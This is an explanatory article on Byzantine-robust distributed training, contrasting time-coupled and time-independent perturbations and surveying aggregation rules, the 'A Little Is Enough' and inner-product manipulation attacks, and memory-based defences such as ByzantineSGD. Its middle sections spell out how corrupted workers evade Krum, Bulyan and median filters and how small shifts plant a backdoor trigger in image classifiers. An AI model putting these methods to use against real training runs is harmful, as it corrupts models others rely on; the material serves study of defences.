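# Time-coupled and time-independent attacks on distributed learning, and the defences that use memory

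## Distributed training with untrusted workers, and what it means for an attack to be coupled in time

Distributed learning is the training of one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Usually, a central server keeps the model and workers do most of the computing. Each worker calculates from its own sample of the data how the model should change, and the server combines the results. The server sees only the results and cannot easily check that they were calculated honestly, so a broken or hostile worker can damage a model that everyone else is training properly. Byzantine-robust learning is the study of how to train a good model despite such workers. Since 2019, much of the research has focused on the difference between attacks that change at random from round to round, so that their effects mostly cancel, and attacks that push the model in the same direction every round, so that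 their effects add up.

In a data centre, a worker that returns wrong results most likely has faulty hardware. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites Meta's count of six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training, all caused by chips that returned wrong results without raising an error. Open training runs must also deal with workers controlled by strangers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a language model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet links, with peers who could join and leave freely. *Agora* (2026) reports a run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, spent 40 days training a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Both systems are more complex than the setup used in most of the theory, a single server connected to a set of workers, but they too must handle workers that may return wrong results.

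### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters x. A loss function f(x) measures how badly the model does, and the gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss by many small steps against an estimate of that gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, give the distributed version in a form that most of the literature shares. In round t:

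1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all n workers.
2. Worker i draws a random sample of data and computes gᵢ, the gradient of the loss on that sample.
3. The worker sends gᵢ to the server.
4. The server waits for every message, averages them, and takes a step of size η: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n.

Honest workers send different gradients because they drew different samples. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) states the standard assumptions that each honest gradient equals ∇f(x) on average and that its expected squared distance from ∇f(x) is at most σ². Averaging n independent gradients cuts that variance to σ²/n, so with 25 workers the typical error falls from σ to σ/5.

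Some scatter among honest messages is therefore normal, and a server that threw out every gradient that differed from the rest would throw out honest work. Larger samples would shrink the scatter, but not cheaply. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, calculate that a defence built on this alone needs samples that grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, which comes to something like T² gradient evaluations per worker. (All of this supposes that the workers draw on the same pool of data. If they hold different data their true gradients differ as well, a complication known as heterogeneity, which can wait.)

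### What a Byzantine worker may do

The word "Byzantine" goes back to a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In distributed learning, a Byzantine worker is one that may send any message, whether or not it means harm. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes alongside deliberate attack. An attacker doesn't need to own the machine if they control the connection between the worker and the server.

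Theorists usually assume the worst about what such workers know. The workers may collude, and Karimireddy and colleagues let them see everything the honest workers compute. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) also gives them the server's program and its random numbers, but does not let them alter the data stored on the machines. Few real attackers know this much, but a guarantee that holds against an all-knowing attacker also holds against a weaker one and against accidents. The model does limit the number of Byzantine workers to at most a fraction δ of the total, where δ is below one half.

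A single Byzantine worker can make a plain average equal any vector U. If there are n workers, it sends nU minus the sum of the other workers' messages. Suppose ten workers train a model with a single parameter, and the nine honest gradients average 1. If the tenth worker sends −19, the average becomes (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the server steps in the wrong direction. In *Brief Announcement*, Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so reweighting the workers does not help. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging a random subset does not help either, since the attacker is allowed to know which subset the server will pick.

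That attack is easy to detect, because −19 stands out among nine messages near 1. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with something a minority of workers cannot move far, such as a median. This limits the damage in a round but does not remove it, because a Byzantine worker can keep its message within the spread of the honest ones, where it looks like ordinary sampling noise. Dorfman and colleagues estimate that the resulting bias is on the order of σ√δ per round. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, that is roughly 0.45σ, up to a constant factor. Whether an error of this size matters depends on what happens in later rounds.

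### Two kinds of perturbation

In round t, after any filtering by the server, Byzantine messages leave an error eₜ of length b in the combined gradient. The perturbation is time-independent if the attackers choose eₜ afresh each round, with no consistent direction, and time-coupled if the errors from different rounds correlate so that their effects add up.

A server that examines one round at a time may be unable to tell a time-coupled attack from a time-independent one. Suppose one attacker tosses a coin once, before training starts, and adds +b or −b in every round according to the result, while a second attacker tosses a new coin each round. The two attacks differ only in how their rounds are related. In any given round, both attackers add +b or −b with equal probability, so no test on that round's messages can distinguish them.

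That relation decides how far the errors carry. The squared length of their sum is

‖e₁ + … + e_T‖² = Σₜ ‖eₜ‖² + 2 Σₛ<ₜ ⟨eₛ, eₜ⟩,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of rounds and ⟨eₛ, eₜ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive if two errors point broadly the same way. The first sum is b²T in either case. For independent errors with mean zero the pairs contribute nothing on average, and the typical length of the total is b√T. For errors that all point the same way each pair contributes its full b², and the total is bT.

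The coupling need not be perfect. If the errors in every pair of rounds have a correlation of only 0.01, the typical total over 10,000 rounds is about 1,005b, compared with 100b for independent errors and 10,000b for fully aligned ones. Nobody would notice so small a correlation from a handful of pairs, but there are so many pairs that it multiplies the drift by about ten.

The term "time-coupled" comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who applied it in 2021 to two attacks that had already been published. One was the inner-product attack of Xie and colleagues. The other was from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), which described the same idea as "consistently applying small changes to many parameters".

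The two attacks push "the same way" in different senses. The convergence attack of Baruch and colleagues shifts each parameter by a multiple of its standard deviation, always with the same sign, so its direction is more or less fixed. In the attack of Xie and colleagues, the Byzantine workers send a multiple of the true gradient with its sign reversed. That vector turns as the gradient turns, but it always works against the descent, and the effects still accumulate. Time-coupled errors can also occur without an attacker. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of hardware faults in language-model training, notes that some defective processors err sporadically and others consistently, and that silent errors can accumulate over very many updates. A chip that always erred in the same direction would produce a time-coupled perturbation.

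### Persistent direction and persistent membership

The word "persistent" is ambiguous when applied to a time-coupled attack, and this has caused some confusion. It can mean that the perturbation keeps the same direction over time or that the same group of workers keeps producing it, and neither implies the other.

| | The same workers are Byzantine in every round | The set of Byzantine workers changes |
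|---|---|---|
| **The perturbation keeps its direction** | A fixed group pushes the model the same way, round after round. | Different workers lie in different rounds, but every lie pushes the same way. |
| **The perturbation has no consistent direction** | A fixed group sends errors that it picks afresh each round. | Different workers err in different rounds, in unrelated directions. |

Papers differ on whether the set of faulty workers can change during training. Chen and colleagues let the attacker take over a different set of machines each round, and Xie and colleagues also allow the faulty workers to change. Karimireddy and colleagues assume a fixed set. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) make the same assumption for their main result in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, though a variant of their method tolerates some changes in which workers are faulty.

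Which workers are Byzantine can change over time, either by an attacker's design or by accident. Dorfman and colleagues mention attackers who alternate between honest and dishonest behaviour to avoid detection, and software updates that open or close a security hole. The Byzantine share can also change as workers come and go. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that the share among the workers present can exceed what an aggregation rule tolerates even when the share in the whole population does not.

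The sum of errors above does not depend on which workers sent them, so the same sequence of errors produces the same model whether one group sent them all or a new group took over each day. Membership matters because it affects what the server can learn from its records. The server can learn much less from worker 7's record if worker 7 was honest last week and is Byzantine today.

### How the errors accumulate

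When the loss is nearly flat, the true gradient does little to correct errors. The server multiplies each error by the step size η, so over T rounds an error of size b that stays the same every round moves the model by about ηbT, while errors of the same size in independent random directions move it by about ηb√T. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, these distances are about 100b and b.

Honest noise is independent across rounds because each sample is new. Its total effect therefore grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while that of a fixed bias grows linearly, so small biases are more dangerous than they look. Suppose the average over 25 workers carries noise of σ/5 per round, and a fixed bias of σ/100, one twentieth of the noise, gets past the filter. After 400 rounds the two have moved the model equally far, and after 10,000 the bias has moved it five times as far.

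On most losses the drift does not go on for ever, because the gradient grows as the model leaves the minimum and pulls it back. The simplest case is a single parameter with loss μx²/2, where μ is the curvature and the best value is x = 0. The true gradient is μx. With a fixed bias b the update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(μxₜ + b),

and for any step size small enough to be stable (ημ below 2) the model comes to rest where μx + b = 0, at x = −b/μ. The step size has dropped out. It affects only the time the model takes to get there: with μ = 1, a model that starts at the minimum covers nine tenths of the distance in 22 rounds at η = 0.1, and in about 230 at η = 0.01. A bias of the same size that always opposes the true gradient, as in the reversed-gradient attack, holds the model at the same distance b/μ, on whichever side it happens to be.

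Now let the sign of b be a fresh coin toss each round. The model has no displaced resting point. It jitters around zero, and once the jitter has settled its variance V must satisfy V = (1 − ημ)²V + η²b², since each round shrinks the old displacement by a factor 1 − ημ and adds a new independent kick of size ηb. Solving for V gives a standard deviation of

b√(η/(μ(2 − ημ))).

This is the one-parameter case of a theorem that *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) proves for any number of parameters. The theorem does not require Gaussian noise, so it covers a coin toss. At μ = 1, smaller steps shrink the scatter caused by the random perturbation from 0.229b at η = 0.1 to 0.071b at η = 0.01, but the fixed bias still displaces the model by the full b.

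The flat-loss arithmetic explains why. The pull of the loss erases an old displacement over roughly 1/(ημ) rounds, so the model carries error from only about that many rounds at any time. A smaller η makes each push weaker but lets more of them accumulate. For pushes in one direction, the two effects cancel exactly: ηb × 1/(ημ) = b/μ. Random pushes add up only as the square root of their number, so a factor of √η remains, which the server can make as small as it likes if it is willing to train for longer.

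None of this is peculiar to one parameter. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, studied gradients with a bias of size at most b plus zero-mean noise of variance s². They considered losses steep enough that the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the remaining excess loss. After enough rounds, their bound on that excess is

b²/(2μ) + ηLs²/(2μ),

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The second term shrinks with the step size and the first does not. The toy example shows that the first term is no artefact of the proof, since a model resting at −b/μ has an excess loss of exactly b²/(2μ).

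The curvature μ is in the denominator, so a given bias does more harm when the loss is flatter. In an extreme case from Ajalloeian and Stich, the loss is curved near its minimum but has a constant slope of 1 further out, and every gradient has a bias of −2. A model that starts on the right-hand slope should move left, but the server receives 1 − 2 = −1 and moves it right. The slope there is still 1, so the model keeps moving right and never comes back, whatever the step size.

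## 2017 to 2019: filters that examine one round, and two attacks that defeat them

The first robust aggregation rules worked on one round at a time. The server combined the n messages it had just received in a way that was less fragile than averaging, updated the model and discarded the messages. Researchers proved limits on the error in any one round, but two papers in 2019 showed that errors within those limits could ruin a model.

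Five rules from this period appear throughout the later literature. To define them, let q = δn be the number of Byzantine workers that the server allows for, d the number of parameters in the model, and σⱼ the standard deviation of honest workers' noise in parameter j, so that σ² is the sum of the σⱼ².

### Five aggregation rules

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it has received for each parameter and keeps the middle one. If fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, the result stays within the range of the honest values, however extreme the Byzantine values are.

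The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, but the server discards the extreme values and averages the rest. Baruch and colleagues distinguish several versions, including one that drops the q largest and the q smallest values. In their experiments, they used a version that keeps the n − 2q values closest to the median.

The geometric median of n messages, each treated as a point in space, is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single parameter, this is the ordinary median. The geometric median is difficult to compute exactly, so *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) uses the medoid instead, which is the message with the smallest total distance to the others.

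Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, also outputs one of the messages it receives. Two Byzantine workers can defeat a rule that picks the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. The point that minimises this sum is the average, so one attacker sends an enormous vector to drag the average far away, and the other sends a vector exactly at the new average. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant messages. It scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the message with the lowest score. The guarantee requires n > 2q + 2. A more thorough method would search for the tightest cluster of n − q messages, but El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that with 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, this would take more than five months per round.

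Bulyan fixes a weakness that Krum shares with other distance-based rules. Two messages can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every parameter or enormously in one. Honest gradients differ slightly in each of the d parameters, which adds up to a distance of roughly σⱼ√d. An attacker can therefore change a single parameter by that whole distance and match the honest average in all the others. In a model with a million parameters, that change is about a thousand times the usual noise.

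In Bulyan, the server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen message each time, until it has selected n − 2q messages. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4q selected values closest to their median, so that one extreme value cannot distort the average. Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than Krum does. It needs n ≥ 4q + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the workers may be Byzantine.

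### What the guarantees covered

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's expected output lies within a distance Cσ of the true gradient, where

C² = 2(n − q + [q(n − q − 2) + q²(n − q − 1)]/(n − 2q − 2)).

If the gradient is longer than Cσ, an error of that size cannot make the expected output point against the gradient, and training makes progress. If the gradient is shorter, the proof no longer applies, and Blanchard and colleagues wrote that Byzantine workers may then exploit the noise to bias the server's choice. They concluded that training reaches a basin where the loss is "almost flat", which is not necessarily a minimum.

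How flat depends on C, which can be large. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, C is about 23, so the guarantee holds only when the gradient is more than about 23 times as long as a typical worker's noise. Larger samples reduce the noise, but only as the square root of the sample size.

Much of that factor comes from the proof and not from Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its robustness coefficient κ\*, the largest possible value of

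‖output − honest mean‖² / (average squared distance of honest messages from their mean),

over every set of n messages and every choice of n − q of them as the honest ones. They put Krum's coefficient at no more than (√2 + 1)²(n − q)/(n − 2q), slightly below the 6(n − q)/(n − 2q) in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum is a variant that averages several low-scoring messages, and engineers had preferred it to Krum for years. For the same 51 workers, the new bounds place Krum's worst error between 1.3 and 2.9 times the honest spread (the square root of the denominator above).

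No robust rule can guarantee zero error. Suppose that, for some parameter, q workers send 1 and the other n − q send 0. If the workers that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest workers agree perfectly, and a robust rule has to output 0. If q of the workers that sent 0 are Byzantine instead, the honest mean is q/(n − q). The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must also output 0 in the second, where its squared error is κ\* = q/(n − 2q) times the variance of the honest values. Bareilles and colleagues prove that this lower limit applies to every robust rule. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, the limit is an error of two thirds of the honest standard deviation.

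Each of these bounds covers a single round, so a rule can meet its bound in each of 10,000 rounds while the error points in the same direction in all of them.

### A Little Is Enough

The attack of Baruch and colleagues makes use of the room that honest noise provides. In each round the attackers estimate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values for every parameter j, and every corrupted worker then sends

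μⱼ + zσⱼ,

with the same z for all parameters. (In their version workers send updated parameters in place of gradients. When each worker takes a single step, the two differ only by a known shift and scale.) The attackers do not have to spy on anyone. Their own machines can compute honest results first, and if they control enough of them, those results give a fair estimate of μⱼ and σⱼ.

The number z should be as large as possible without making the corrupted workers look like outliers. Baruch and colleagues chose it so that the median lands on the attackers' value, and worked through a case with 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted:

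1. A majority is 26, so the attackers need s = 26 − 24 = 2 honest workers whose values lie even further from the mean than their own.
2. They look for the point that a fraction (n − s)/n = 48/50 = 0.96 of a normal distribution lies below. That point is z = 1.75.
3. All 24 send μⱼ + 1.75σⱼ. If two honest values lie above that, 26 of the 50 values are at or above the attackers' value, and the median is the attackers' value.

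The second step slightly overestimates how many honest workers lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations. It takes 4% of all 50 workers, which is two, but only 26 are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one. A conference reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues wrote the condition over the honest workers alone, replacing (n − s)/n with (n − q − s)/(n − q), which gives 24/26 and a z of about 1.4. The attack is somewhat weaker with this z but works the same way.

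Baruch and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 51 workers, the smallest number for which Bulyan tolerates 12 Byzantine ones. They first applied the shift to all 51 workers, with no defence, to see how large it must be to do damage. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network reached 59.6% accuracy without a shift, 28.4% at z = 0.5, 20.9% at z = 1 and 17.5% at z = 1.5, where guessing would score 10%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 77.8% at z = 1.5. Baruch and colleagues attributed the difference to CIFAR-10 being harder, which makes workers disagree more and so increases σⱼ.

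Next they corrupted only 20% of the workers, about ten, and shifted the values those workers sent by one standard deviation on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under the plain average. (These losses must be relative to 59.6%, since accuracy can't fall by 66 percentage points from there.) With only 5% of the workers corrupted, two or three machines, accuracy under Krum still fell by 33%.

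The convergence tests used z values of 1 and 1.5, which are larger than the formula gives. For 12 corrupted workers out of 51, s is 14, the fraction is 37/51, and z is about 0.6. For ten corrupted workers, z is about 0.5. At the values tested, the attackers are too far from the mean to capture the median, so the argument that the attack is undetectable does not apply to the experiments that made it famous. The attack still worked, for reasons that differ from rule to rule.

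### Why the plain average did best

The plain average dilutes the shift. If 10 of 51 workers move their values by one standard deviation, σⱼ, the average moves by (10/51)σⱼ, or about 0.2σⱼ. Robust rules discard some messages, and under this attack they discard honest workers' messages and keep the attackers'.

If the honest noise is normal, the ten corrupted values at +σⱼ raise the median used by the trimmed mean to about 0.3σⱼ. The server then keeps the 31 values closest to that median, including all ten corrupted ones. Of the 20 honest values it discards, about 14 come from the low side, where they would have balanced the attack, and only six from the high side. The attack therefore moves the trimmed mean by about 0.5σⱼ, more than twice as far as it moves the plain average.

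Krum does worse because it uses only one message. The expected squared distance between two honest messages is 2σ², since each contributes its own noise. A corrupted message has only the shift and no noise, so its squared distance to an honest message is (1 + z²)σ² on average. At z = 1 this is also 2σ², so a corrupted message is as close to the honest messages as they are to each other. But the ten corrupted messages are identical, so the distance between them is zero. Each message's score is the sum of its squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. For an honest message this comes to about 39 × 2σ² = 78σ², and for a corrupted one to nine zeros plus 30 × 2σ² = 60σ². Krum picks a corrupted message because its score is lower, and the model takes the full shift of one standard deviation.

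The accuracies agree with this. A 66% loss leaves an accuracy of about 20%, which is almost exactly what Baruch and colleagues measured when they shifted every worker by one standard deviation.

Bulyan has the same problem. If its first stage selects all ten corrupted messages, they make up about a third of the 31 it keeps and shift the median. The second stage then averages only the 11 values closest to that shifted median.

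| Rule | Shift per round, rough estimate for normal noise | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σⱼ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σⱼ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σⱼ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0σⱼ | 66% | 20% |

The estimates in the second column are crude, but they put the rules in the right order. They do not match the result of the MNIST test, which had 12 attackers at z = 1.5. For that setting, the same arithmetic gives a corrupted message a score of 84.5σ² and an honest one 74σ², so Krum should have chosen an honest worker, but Baruch and colleagues report that it chose the corrupted ones. Real gradient noise is presumably less regular than the noise the calculation is based on.

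Plain averaging is still not a defence, because a single worker can set the average to any value. Baruch and colleagues suggest that attackers who don't know which rule the server uses could assign one worker to that crude attack and the rest to the subtle one.

The small shifts can also plant a backdoor. In a second set of experiments, 12 of the 51 workers tried to make the network put any picture with a bright square in one corner into a class the attackers had chosen. They used z = 0.2, well inside the range that the formula allows. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% of marked pictures under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, compared with 7% under the plain average. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 50% in every case, which gave little reason to suspect an attack. On MNIST, with larger shifts and more weight on the backdoor, the network trained with the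 plain average misclassified every marked picture.

One reviewer complained that three models on small datasets with a fixed set-up were far from enough, and that the paper ignored DRACO, a defence in which workers repeat one another's computations so that the server can recover the correct result. Another noted that the paper did not say whether the 12 corrupted workers had used only their own data, and that without this the claim about attackers who do not spy would lack support. A third wondered whether the paper was only saying that defences fail outside their own assumptions. That is a fair description, but the assumption was that honest gradients vary little compared with their length, and Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) reported in the conference abstract that these gradients vary enough for the attack even on data as simple as MNIST.

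These rules also needed less computation than the stronger filters that Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) contrast them with in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*. The stronger filters find the direction in which the messages vary most and remove outliers along it. A shift of one standard deviation is easy to miss in any single parameter, but if the honest noise spreads evenly over the parameters, a shift in all of them at once stands out along its own direction. The worst-case error of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median grows as √(δd) times the largest standard deviation in any direction, while that of the stronger filters grows only as √δ times the same quantity. With the stronger filters in place, models lost less than 5% of their performance to earlier attacks.

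Finding that direction exactly takes on the order of d³ operations, so practical versions split the parameters into chunks and filter each chunk separately. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack that biases every chunk a little. With 20% of the vectors corrupted, it reduced the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10%. Even a filter with unlimited computing power would leave an error of order √δ in each round, and nothing would stop that error from pointing in the same direction every time.

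### Inner product manipulation

When the gradient is short, a bound on the output's distance from it barely constrains the output's direction. Xie and colleagues start from the condition for descent, which is that the loss falls on average only if the inner product ⟨∇f(x), output⟩ is positive. If the output can be off by b and the gradient is longer than b, the condition holds whatever the attackers do. Once the gradient is shorter than b, the attackers may be able to reverse the update without breaking the bound. The gradient shrinks as training goes well, but the noise that determines b does not, so the attack gets easier as the model approaches a good solution. Xie and colleagues did not dispute the earlier theorems, but argued that a bound on distance was the wrong guarantee.

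A five-worker example shows how the median can fail. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. An honest worker sent that value, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest mean, so the model moves the wrong way.

The general argument covers the worst case for the median, n − 2q = 1, in which the Byzantine workers are one short of a majority. If the true gradient in some parameter is positive, the attackers send values below every honest one. They occupy the lowest q places, and the median becomes the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues use a known bound on the expected size of the smallest of several random values to prove that the median points uphill on average if every component of the gradient is smaller than

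σⱼ/√(n − q − 1),

where σⱼ stands for the smallest of the noise levels. For 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this is 0.29σⱼ.

That bound holds for any noise distribution, so it is conservative. If the noise is normal, the smallest of 13 honest values lies on average 1.67σⱼ below their mean, and the attack succeeds against any gradient component smaller than that. A component of that size is well above the noise in the average of the 13 honest values, so the server could easily have found the right direction if it had known which workers were honest.

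Krum requires the opposite approach. It rejects large vectors, so the attackers all send −ε times the honest average, with a small ε. Their messages are identical and lie near zero, not far from the honest ones. In an example with nine workers, the honest values are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three Byzantine workers send −0.1. Krum scores each message by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and selects the message with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of a Byzantine message are its two copies and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which give it a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum outputs −0.1.

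The theorem behind this example applies only when there are more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, which means more than 20 for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. Xie and colleagues point out that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their experiment went far beyond the cases it covers.

In that experiment, 25 workers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues let training run normally for a while, then replaced 12 of the gradients with −ε times the average of the other 13. Against Krum, they replaced 11 gradients with −ε times the average of the other 14. They repeated each run ten times.

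- The median failed at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. At ε = −10, where the false gradients are large but point the right way, it coped.
- At ε = 0, where the Byzantine workers simply send zeros, training under the median stalled.
- Krum failed at small values of ε and also at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10.

With 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero unless all 13 honest workers agree on the sign, and near the end of training they seldom do. This explains the result for zeros. In the set-up of Blanchard and colleagues, the server enters a zero for any message that fails to arrive, so 12 crashed machines would have the same effect on the median without any attacker.

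Earlier tests had missed these failures because they used different attacks. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but they made it very long, and Krum rejects very long gradients. Tests of the median had used mislabelled data. Xie and colleagues think this probably put false values on both sides of the honest ones, so that they cancelled out.

Here too, the plain average would have withstood the subtle version of the attack. If 11 of 25 workers send −0.1 times the honest average (ε = 0.1), the plain average is (14 − 1.1)/25, or about 0.52, times the honest average, so the model still moves downhill at about half speed. Krum outputs −0.1 times the honest average, so the model moves slowly uphill. At ε = 10, the plain average points uphill at nearly four times the honest length, while Krum is safe.

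Which attack does more harm depends on the setting. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, 2021) tested both attacks against Krum, the median, Bulyan and a minimum-diameter rule, with 15 workers of whom three or six were Byzantine. A Little Is Enough did more damage. The workers added random noise to protect the privacy of the data and averaged their gradients over time, so the comparison doesn't carry over directly to the original experiments. But added noise helps to hide an attack whose shift is set in standard deviations. Guerraoui and colleagues also found that models often reached reasonable accuracy even when the noise exceeded what the theory allowed, and concluded that existing attacks were probably not the worst possible.

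### Attackers without memory

Both attacks are time-coupled, but neither requires the attackers to remember earlier rounds. In each round they compute the honest mean, and for A Little Is Enough also the standard deviations, and then send their messages. The rounds are correlated because the attackers apply the same formula every time. A standard deviation is never negative, so +zσⱼ pushes parameter j upwards in every round, and −ε times the average opposes the descent wherever the model is.

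Because the sign is fixed, the shifts accumulate across rounds. Under the plain average with ten corrupted workers and z = 1, the shift of 0.2σⱼ per round adds up to 20σⱼ over 100 rounds. If the attackers chose between μⱼ + zσⱼ and μⱼ − zσⱼ by coin toss each round, the total would be only about 2σⱼ.

The attacks also don't depend on which workers carry them out. Xie and colleagues allow the set of faulty workers to change between rounds, and they report replacing the gradients of a randomly selected subset in each iteration of their experiments. With 12 of 25 workers chosen afresh each time, every worker is Byzantine in about 48% of rounds, and over a long run no worker's record looks worse than any other's.

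## 2018 to 2021: filters that keep a running total for each worker

If the same workers attack in every round, their records eventually look worse than the others', and a server that keeps records can find them. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that this works for convex losses about a year before the two attacks of 2019 appeared. To avoid large samples, they asked each worker for one gradient per round and averaged over the rounds.

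### A threshold that grows more slowly than a bias

The server can add up all the gradients that each worker has sent. Every honest worker's total contains the same sum of true gradients, so after t rounds honest totals differ only by noise of about σ√t. A worker that adds a constant bias of length b in every round shifts its total by bt. The server does not know the true gradients, but because most workers are honest, it can measure how far each total is from a point near the middle of the others.

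With b = σ/10 and a threshold of 3σ√t, the bias stays hidden for a long time:

| Round | Typical noise in an honest total | Threshold | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10σ | 30σ | 10σ |
| 400 | 20σ | 60σ | 40σ |
| 900 | 30σ | 90σ | 90σ |
| 2,500 | 50σ | 150σ | 250σ |

The accumulated bias reaches the threshold at about round 900, with the worker's own noise shifting the crossing a little in any one run. In general, the crossing comes at round (3σ/b)², so a bias half as large takes four times as long to detect. If an attacker chose the sign of its bias at random each round, the server would probably never detect it, but the errors would also mostly cancel in the model.

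### ByzantineSGD

The method of Alistarh and colleagues, ByzantineSGD, rests on two assumptions besides convexity. An honest gradient is never further than some distance M from the true one, and the server keeps the model within a distance D of its starting point x₁. Write gᵢ(k) for the gradient that worker i sends in round k. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server updates two totals for each worker, the vector Bᵢ = Σₖ gᵢ(k) and the single number Aᵢ = Σₖ ⟨gᵢ(k), xₖ − x₁⟩.
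2. It takes the ordinary median of the numbers Aᵢ. For the vectors, it picks any worker whose total lies within the threshold of more than half of all the totals.
3. It permanently removes any worker whose Aᵢ or Bᵢ is further from the median than the threshold allows, or whose latest gradient is more than 4M from a median gradient.
4. It updates the model with the gradients of the remaining workers.

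The threshold for the vectors is 4M√(Tℓ), where ℓ = log(16nT/p) and p is the risk of failure that the server accepts. The threshold for the numbers is D times as large. Both come from a 1994 inequality by Pinelis. If X₁, …, X_t are random vectors no longer than M, and each is zero on average given the ones before it, then with probability at least 1 − p

‖X₁ + … + X_t‖² ≤ 2M²t log(2/p).

Honest noise meets this condition although the rounds are not independent. The point xₖ depends on the noise of earlier rounds, but the sample that a worker draws there is new. The running sum of such a sequence is called a martingale. Alistarh and colleagues apply the inequality to every worker and every round at once, so n and T appear in the logarithm. With high probability, all honest totals stay within 2M√(tℓ) of the true sum, so no two are more than 4M√(tℓ) apart and the server removes no honest worker.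 The number of parameters d does not appear in the threshold.

These thresholds are much looser than the one in the example. With 25 workers, 10,000 rounds and a 1% risk of failure, the threshold for the vectors is about 1,780M, so a constant bias below roughly 0.18M goes undetected for the whole run. Over a million rounds, the limit on undetected bias falls to 0.02M.

### The harm an undetected attacker can do

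Some attackers will stay below the thresholds, and the proof has to limit the damage they do. This is the step that needs convexity. A convex loss lies above all its tangents, so if x\* is the minimum,

f(xₖ) − f(x\*) ≤ ⟨∇f(xₖ), xₖ − x\*⟩.

Gradient descent with accurate gradients keeps the right-hand side small on average. If a worker sends ∇f(xₖ) + eₖ instead, what matters for the bound is mainly ⟨eₖ, xₖ − x\*⟩. The server cannot compute this because it doesn't know x\*, but it can split the sum:

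Σₖ ⟨eₖ, xₖ − x\*⟩ = Σₖ ⟨eₖ, xₖ − x₁⟩ + ⟨Σₖ eₖ, x₁ − x\*⟩.

The first term on the right is the error in the worker's Aᵢ, and the second is at most D times the error in its Bᵢ. The server tests both totals, so a worker that passes can contribute at most 16DM√(Tℓ) over the whole run. Averaged over all rounds and workers, the contributions of undetected attackers raise the excess loss by roughly δDM√(ℓ/T), which approaches zero as T grows.

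The vector total Bᵢ would not be enough by itself. Suppose a model with one parameter moves back and forth across its starting point and an attacker always pushes it outwards. The leftward and rightward pushes cancel in Bᵢ, but they all change Aᵢ in the same direction.

No method can do much better than this. Alistarh and colleagues consider a server that must reach accuracy ε on a linear loss between −D and D, which requires determining whether the slope is ε/D or −ε/D. After T rounds, honest workers' totals differ between the two cases by 2εT/D, and each total carries noise of about M√T. A small fraction δ of Byzantine workers can hide a difference of about δ times that noise. T must therefore be at least of order δ²M²D²/ε², and solving for ε gives δDM/√T again.

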